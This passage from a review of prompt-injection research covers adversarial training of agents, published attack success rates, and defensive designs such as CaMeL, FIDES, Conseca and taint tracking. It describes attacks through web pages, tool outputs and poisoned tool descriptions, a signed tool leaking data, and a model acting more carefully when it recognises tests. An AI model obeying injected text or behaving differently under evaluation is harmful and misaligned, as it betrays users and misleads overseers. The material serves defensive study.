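| New attacks by GPT-Red on scenarios like those in the competition | below 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a type of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The stored attacks were fixed texts, and the one apparent success turned out to be a grading error. In the second test, GPT-Red could revise its attacks, and OpenAI's safeguards outside the model were off. The third test included the whole field of agentic coding and the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. The model had already trained on the weaker half. Some of the failures may come from ambiguous cases or faulty scoring, which Wallace and colleagues say can prevent any model from reaching a perfect score.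 Still, the first result alone would give the false impression that the problem is solved.

GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that build up over several turns of a conversation. Wallace and colleagues plan to cover these better. The image exercises already include altered documents and advertisements on web pages, which an agent may see as part of a screenshot.

### Learning to do the task as well as resist the attack

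Hashmi and colleagues put more emphasis on ordinary competence. In October 2026 they trained a small web agent, based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, by having it practise filling in forms on simulated web pages. A "world model", another language model, simulated the pages by predicting how they would change after each action.

In the first stage of AdvSim2Real, a task-writing model earned the most reward for tasks that the agent solved about half the time, because tasks that the agent always or never solves teach it little. The second stage added an attacking model, which could place one instruction on a page during each task. The attacker earned a reward only if the agent completed the task without the attack and then failed when attacked, so it got no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

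The researchers tested the agent on 150 tasks with three attackers from the training process and with Kimi K3, a much stronger model that had played no part in it:

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi K3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After practising tasks | 79.33% | 54.34% | – |
| After training against attackers | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |

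These figures are the share of tasks completed, so higher is better. The training improved performance both with and without attacks, so the agent did not become less useful as it became more resistant. But about two-thirds of its gain against the training attackers came from the first stage, before it had seen any injections. An agent that understands its task better may be harder to divert from it.

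The rest of the gain is modest. Before training, the agent completed 31% as many tasks under attack by Kimi K3 as without an attack, and afterwards 38% as many. Skipping the first stage, in which the agent practiced tasks, lowered final performance by 4.67 points without attacks but by only 0.44 points under the training attackers. The practice may therefore mainly have improved competence that later training against attackers could not fully provide.

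The attacker only had to stop the agent from completing its task and did not need to steal anything, so a failed task is not always a successful attack in the usual sense. The results in the simulator were also judged by a language model that read the same hostile pages as the agent. Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent from the first stage in a real browser, without attacks, and it submitted the right form in 44.44% of runs, up from 25.56% before training. They did not test the final, more resistant agent in a real browser.

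### What the laboratories report

Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table includes results from these cards, the two tests of GPT-5.6 on Gray Swan scenarios, and DeepMind's agent-swarm study. All the results are for injections in text that an agent encounters while working, not in tool descriptions. A dash means the detail was not reported with the figure.

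| Model | Setting | Attack | Safeguards outside the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | Up to 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | Up to 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | Repeated attempts | Off | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | Repeated attempts | On | 0.5% per attempt |
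| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | – | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 | Gray Swan scenarios | Fixed human attacks | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Gray Swan scenarios | Adaptive, by GPT-Red | Off | Below 4% per attempt |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | – | – | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tool outputs | Adaptive, 320 queries | Off | 34% of scenarios |

The rows don't form a ranking. The Opus 4.6 figures, from VentureBeat's report on that model's system card, count attacks that had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, attacks would have succeeded in almost all of them within 25 independent attempts, but about a fifth resisted all 200. Some scenarios must therefore be much safer than others.

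Safeguards outside the model, such as a separate program that looks for attacks, can make more difference than a new model. With Opus 4.8, they cut the success rate of attacks in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. The models themselves also improved. In the same comparison, the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on sale at the time.

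The coding figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary gives a rate of 2.09% for Opus 4.8, about five times as high. But Opus 4.6 scored 0% in an earlier coding test, also with 200 attempts. Either the models briefly became worse or, perhaps more likely, the attacks became stronger, but we can't tell which by comparing figures from two different system cards.

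OpenAI's tests have also changed. The tests in the April 2026 GPT-5.5 card used known attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as email, while the GPT-5.6 tests included an attacker that could adapt. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the October result as a resistance rate, equivalent to the 2.87% failure rate in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's August figures. If the tests were the same, the failure rate fell by about a quarter, a much smaller improvement than the sixfold improvement on direct attacks.

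Google has used automated attacks on Gemini since at least May 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) described a system that constantly probes the model for weaknesses. The Gemini figure in the table comes from the agent-swarm study, in which the attackers pursued harmless goals.

### Is training keeping pace?

Developers have clearly made their models more resistant to the attackers available to them. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's success rate on a broad set of tests fell with every new model release. But GPT-Red is built on GPT-5.5, so its success rate against GPT-5.6 does not show how well an attacker built on a newer model would do. In the swarm study, the only attacker that could break Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries was Gemini 4 Argon itself. A developer who tests a new model with an attacker built on the previous generation may therefore overestimate how safe the model will be once outsiders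 have equally capable models.

Progress is also uneven across releases. Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on Anthropic's safety tests for coding and computer use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that with GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined and adjusted what the models refuse. Jailbreaks differ from indirect injection, but the decline shows that a new model does not automatically keep its predecessor's resistance.

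Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model is more careful in situations that look like tests, simulated attacks will make it look safer than it is.

### Why resistance may not carry over to another attacker

Suppose that $s(a)$ is the probability that attack text $a$ works on a model, and $P$ is the mix of attacks that the training attacker produces. Training lowers the average

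$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[s(a)],$$

but a new attacker looks for a text that makes $s(a)$ as large as possible, whether or not the training attacker would ever have written it. The average can be close to zero while a few texts still work nearly every time. For example, a failure rate of 0.05% is one in 2,000. If the same text causes that failure reliably, whoever finds it can use it again and again.

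Attacks can be specific to one model. In an early training run that pitted GPT-Red against nine defenders, Wallace and colleagues tried the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight, and many failed. A defender trained only on attacks tailored to another model might therefore learn little about its own weaknesses.

In AdvSim2Real, even the fully trained agent completed far fewer tasks under attack by Kimi K3 than under attack by the training attackers. Kimi K3 was a stronger attacker, and it also attacked more often. It attacked in at least 95% of runs, while the training attackers sometimes did not attack at all during a task.

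Some resistance carries over. The agent's completion rate under Kimi K3 rose by nearly eight percentage points, and almost all of the gain came after the first round of training against attackers. GPT-5.6 also became more resistant on coding tasks, although its injection training included no coding tasks. A broad mix of attackers and tasks seems to help, but nobody can check every text that a future attacker might write. Hashmi and colleagues recommend testing agents with attackers that were not used in their training, and ultimately with one that adapts to the trained agent.

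### Does any of this cover tool descriptions?

GPT-Red's rules do not let it act as the publisher of a poisoned tool. It may alter part of a web page that the agent visits, for instance, but not how the agent's search tool works. In exercises with many functions, the defender receives the functions' schemas, but the attacker can change only the output of one call. The publisher of a malicious MCP server faces no such limits. AdvSim2Real covers only web pages, and the Atlas work concerns what a browser agent encounters on the web.

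It is also unclear where tool descriptions belong in the instruction hierarchy, because its four example levels include tool responses but not tool descriptions. If a host puts a description among the developer's instructions, a model that follows the hierarchy might give it the same authority as those instructions, even if a stranger wrote it. But a model that ranks descriptions as low as tool responses might ignore legitimate advice on using the tool.

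Evidence on whether other training helps models resist attacks in tool descriptions is limited and mixed. OpenAI began using precursors of GPT-Red in training with GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. GPT-5.5 came later, but 12.4% of the static attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's July test still succeeded against it. More than half of the scenarios in that test used tool descriptions. The newest Claude models resisted the same attacks far better, but no study has isolated why.

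Running those scenarios on GPT-5.6 would be a useful next step, since OpenAI trained it with the finished GPT-Red. A large improvement over GPT-5.5 would suggest that resistance to hostile tool outputs carries over to tool descriptions, although other differences between the two models could also explain it.

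## Can agent design limit the harm when a model is misled?

Training makes a model less likely to follow hostile text, but the attackers in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* still misled the most resistant model they faced. Designers can also assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and use ordinary software outside the model to check each action it proposes. Nothing in the model's context can change how that software works.

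Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that holds one person's authority but acts on another's wishes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) argues that an agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy. If outside software limits what the agent can do, safety depends less on how often the model obeys an attacker and more on whether those limits are right.

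Suppose Maya asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to her colleague Priya. An attacker has added a line to the notes that gives an outside address as the recipient. An ordinary agent reads the notes into the same context as Maya's request, so the model may call the email tool with the outside address. The attacker's text is in a tool's output here, as it was in nearly all the tests of the designs below.

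### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" proposal of 2023, which splits the agent in two. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the division of labour. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For Maya's request, the plan might be:

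```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)
send_email(to="Priya", body=summary)
```

The privileged model finishes this program before the notes are opened. The attacker's line reaches only the quarantined model, which can't add a call or change the recipient. The line can still distort the summary.

Separating the models is not enough when the plan needs a value from untrusted data. Suppose Maya asks the agent to send the summary to whoever the notes name as project lead. The plan has to extract an address from the notes, and the attacker's line can supply it. CaMeL therefore tags every value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a small Python function) checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

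The extracted address keeps the tag it inherited from the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows this in a formal model of a similar program, where an address the quarantined model took from an email is still untrusted when the policy checks it. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops at `send_email` without sending the message, even if the notes are honest and name the real project lead.

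CaMeL checks policies as the plan runs, so an agent may do a lot of work before a call fails. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. This check can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It approximates how loops behave, so it may reject some safe plans.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

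*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. It keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses its next action after each result. Every piece of data carries an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If Maya, Priya and Tom may read the notes but only Maya and Priya may read a budget, only Maya and Priya may read a summary of both. The summary is labeled untrusted if either source is untrusted.

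Let $R$ be the recipients of an email and $S$ the people allowed to read its contents. A policy for the email tool can require that

$$\text{the decision to call and the recipient are both trusted, and } R \subseteq S.$$

If the notes entered the main model's context, everything the model wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. The policy would then block an email to Priya as well as one to the attacker. FIDES avoids this by storing the notes in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. A quarantined model writes the summary into a second variable, and the main model calls the email tool with Priya as the recipient and that variable as the message. Only the message is untrusted, so the policy allows the call.

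If the main model instead opens the notes and copies the outside address, the call fails the integrity condition. It also fails the confidentiality condition, because the outsider is not in $S$.

Some tasks depend on what the data contains, such as creating a calendar entry if an email asks for a meeting. In these cases, the quarantined model can return yes or no, and a policy may let the main model act on the answer. The attacker then controls at most one bit. A choice from a fixed list of $n$ options gives the attacker at most $\log_2 n$ bits, far less than free text would.

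These labels track data that moves directly from one place to another. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about private data from the agent's choices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds a related leak in a computer-checked model of a CaMeL-style agent, where a blocked request can reveal private notes if the attacker can see its arguments. Showing only the blocked tool's name was harmless in the same example.

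### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. The task columns below give the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
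| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The zeros mean no attack broke the policies. Costa and colleagues removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, actions the policies allowed, and attacks that altered text without changing what the agent did.

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with policies and 42% for an ordinary agent with the same policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that made better use of the variables, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 percentage points to 16. But a better model can't recover every lost task, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

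CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less. Aljumaily and colleagues cite its original AgentDojo results, in which it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. These results and the FIDES results come from separate experiments, so they don't show which design is better.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo makes such designs look more useful than they are, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues, using a different criterion, classified over 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require replanning, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. They average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's tasks.

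On these tasks, CaMeL lost much of its usefulness because it depends heavily on the initial plan. Li and colleagues conclude that almost all of the ten defences they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. The attacks were fixed texts, so the results may still overstate how secure the defences are.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent queried a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. Each ran CaMeL separately. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the database contained the attacker's text. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction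 and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Separating the channels reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models. They left out data-flow policies, so these results measure only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

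### Least privilege and automatically written policies

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. Maya's agent needs to read one file and send one email, so it doesn't need tools that delete files or make payments. In Costa and colleagues' test, a defence called Tool Filter had the model discard unneeded tools at the start, which cut successful injections from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks presumably used tools the task needed. Tighter permissions would also restrict the tools' arguments, for example by allowing email only to Priya.

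Writing these permissions for every possible request is impractical. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Progent, which generates a least-privilege policy from the user's request and enforces it on later tool calls. On AgentDyn, Progent also lost much of its usefulness, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of setting accurate permissions for larger sets of tools. CaMeL's policies are hard to reuse. *Evolution Under Fire* left CaMeL out of one comparison because its policies were specific to another benchmark.

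In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose Conseca, a system in which a separate language model writes a policy for each task. That model is given the user's request, tool documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as a list of colleagues' addresses, but not emails or the contents of files. Ordinary code then checks every proposed action against the policy. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails. The policy allows email only to company addresses, requires "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deletion. Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can review.

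Tsai and Bagdasarian tried this on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked the inappropriate action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The security test used a single email that asked the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails. That exception was deliberate, but an attacker could exploit it by sending an urgent email.

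The code enforces the rules reliably, but a language model still writes them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's guarantees assume the model writing the policy is safe, and that a misled agent could combine several permitted actions into a harmful sequence. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their prototype judges each action in isolation.

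### Human approval and taint tracking

A system can also require a person to approve risky actions, but people who get too many requests tend to approve them without looking. Taint tracking, which marks data by its origin, can reduce the number of requests by limiting them to actions taken after the agent has read something untrusted.

In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues compared fixed rules, human approval and taint tracking on 13 tasks with 12 simulated tools. They ran only the fixed rules and some prompt-level defences on real models, the old and very small Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The attacks were fixed texts in tool outputs. Each combination of defence and model had 156 attack runs, and the table gives the share in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

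| Defence | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Allowed tools and strict checks on arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1% | 8% |
| Marked untrusted text and a detector, no fixed rules | 10% | 0% |

With task-specific permissions in place, the models still attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, but the software blocked nearly all of these attempts. Every attack that got through came from one task, in which the agent falsified a pressure report that the user had asked it to write. Permission checks could not catch this because the agent was allowed to write the report. The low rates of successful attacks are partly a result of the test design, since the task-specific permissions match the list of authorised actions used for scoring.

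The 7B model completed 99% of ordinary tasks with or without the permissions. The 1.5B model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% because the permissions blocked many of its own mistakes. The detector outperformed the permissions on the 7B model, but it wasn't tested against attacks revised to evade it.

All the figures for human approval and taint tracking come from simulation. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that a reviewer catches a bad request with probability

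$$h = 0.9 \times \max(0.3,\ 1-0.3L)\times 0.93^{k},$$

where $L$ is the average number of harmless requests per task and $k$ counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. A fresh reviewer with no harmless requests to handle catches 90%. After ten earlier attempts, the same reviewer catches about 44%.

Another simulation used a fully compromised model that tried every available attack. With task-specific permissions alone, some attack succeeded in 23.1% of runs, though none was severe. Adding approval triggered by taint tracking reduced this to 8.7% and required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. With approval and taint tracking but no fixed rules, the model achieved a severe action in every run, because it could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake. When the software allowed only one approval request per run and automatically denied the rest, the model achieved a severe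 action in 17.3% of runs. These numbers depend on the assumed reviewer, but any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes gives a persistent attacker repeated chances.

### When the attack is in a tool description

The designs above protect the agent from data it reads during a task. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that tool descriptions are trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues list tool descriptions among the trusted information that CaMeL uses to make its plan, and Tsai and Bagdasarian treat tool documentation as trusted.

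Suppose Maya's notes are clean, but her agent is also connected to a calculator whose description lists the attacker's outside address as the recipient for emails. CaMeL's privileged model reads the description before writing the plan and may include that address in it. The address would then look like part of a trusted plan and pass the integrity check that blocked it when it came from the notes.

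The confidentiality rule can still block the call, because the outsider isn't allowed to read the notes. That protection doesn't apply if the notes are public or the attacker has an account with permission to read them. A fixed list of approved recipients would also block the call. Conseca's policy might not, because its policy writer also reads the tool documentation.

If FIDES labeled even one tool description as untrusted, its policy would block every consequential call. In its formal model, the language model's output inherits the labels of everything the model reads, including tool definitions, so every action the model chose would also be untrusted. A usable version would need some way to keep untrusted descriptions away from the model that makes decisions, even though that model needs descriptions to choose its tools.

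*Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) tested ten models with identical hostile text in tool descriptions and in tool outputs. Models built for agent use followed the text 53.3% of the time when it was in descriptions and 6.7% of the time when it was in outputs. For general models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. Nine of the ten models complied more often when the text was in a description.

Least privilege, which limits an agent to tools that fit the user's request, can help by hiding irrelevant ones, such as a calculator during an email task. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) argues for this approach but acknowledges that it may miss a poisoned tool that is authorised and fits the request. Checks before use, such as hash comparison and scanning, therefore remain necessary. Isolating applications in separate environments can stop a malicious tool from spreading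 harm through other tools, but not from doing harm itself, according to *TRUSTDESC* (2026).

A malicious tool can also undermine the labels through its code. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a tool with a valid signature that reads text in scanned documents. The tool kept a salary sheet from one call and added it to the next call's request to an approved outside service. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts where tools can send data, blocked a direct transfer to an unapproved address but missed this leak in every trial.

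Their solution runs each call in fresh copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination may receive. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs. Calls that needed a single copy took 10–49 milliseconds. Isolating the copies limits what malicious code can reveal, but doesn't stop a poisoned description from misleading the agent.

### Can an attacker always make a forbidden action look legitimate?

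*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) argues that separating instructions from data cannot solve prompt injection, because legitimate work often depends on instructions and claims from other people. The paper uses contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. For example, a patient's test results may go to a doctor but not to an employer.

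An attacker can lie about any of these details. For example, an email might request a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if that is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false. Even when the agent has the facts right, an attacker can argue that the action serves the user's interests. An agent that accepts such claims will sometimes help an attacker, but one that rejects them will sometimes block legitimate work.

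The formal version considers two situations that look identical to the agent after all its checks. The action is appropriate in one and harmful in the other. If the agent acts with probability $p$, it must do so in both, so

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts in the attack}}+\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{blocks the legitimate request}}=1.$$

At least one of these error rates is therefore 50% or more. The proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that every deployment has such a pair, but they expect these pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

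The agent can tell the two situations apart if it can look up the approval in a system that the attacker can't alter. Asking the user also works when the claim is that the user gave permission. It helps less when the claim is about somebody else, because the user may not know either.

A hard limit is also covered by the theorem. It sets $p$ to zero, which stops the attack every time and blocks the legitimate request every time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how costly each mistake is. Suppose a share $q$ of the requests that look alike are hostile, an attack costs $C_a$ and a wrongly blocked request costs $C_b$. The expected cost per request is

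$$q\,p\,C_a+(1-q)(1-p)\,C_b.$$

The expected harm is linear in $p$, so the least harmful policy is always to block or always to allow, unless the two do equal harm. Blocking is better when $qC_a>(1-q)C_b$. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, blocking them all is justified only if an attack does more than 999 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate request. That could easily be true of a large bank transfer, but probably not of a calendar entry. The hostile share $q$ may also rise if attackers learn that the agent always allows such requests.

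Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments mostly test the model's own judgement, with no outside limit on its actions. In one, an attacking model had up to 45 attempts to make an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message the user hadn't authorised. The attacker saw the assistant's instructions and received feedback after each attempt. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the unrevised emails. The successful emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. The assistant's instructions let it decide when sending was appropriate, so a persuasive false claim could change its decision. A rule outside the model that disabled the email tool for requests such as "summarise my inbox" would have blocked all of these messages.

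Another experiment shows that telling a model about a limit does not guarantee that it will comply. An email from a colleague contained two requests, only one of which the user had authorised. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised one in 65% of scenarios. When the user stated explicitly that external messages needed approval, it still did so in 12%. The same statement eliminated violations by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Software that withheld external messages until the user approved them would enforce the limit whether or not the model complied.

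The most pessimistic version of the argument therefore doesn't apply to hard limits. If a rule makes an action impossible, an attacker gains nothing from more attempts or a more convincing story, provided that the software enforces the rule correctly and the attacker can't influence the rule. But the rule also prevents some legitimate work. This loss was small for CaMeL on AgentDojo and much larger on tasks that required replanning. Hard limits also don't prevent the harm an agent can do within its permissions. For example, a rule that only Priya can receive Maya's summary doesn't ensure that the summary is accurate.
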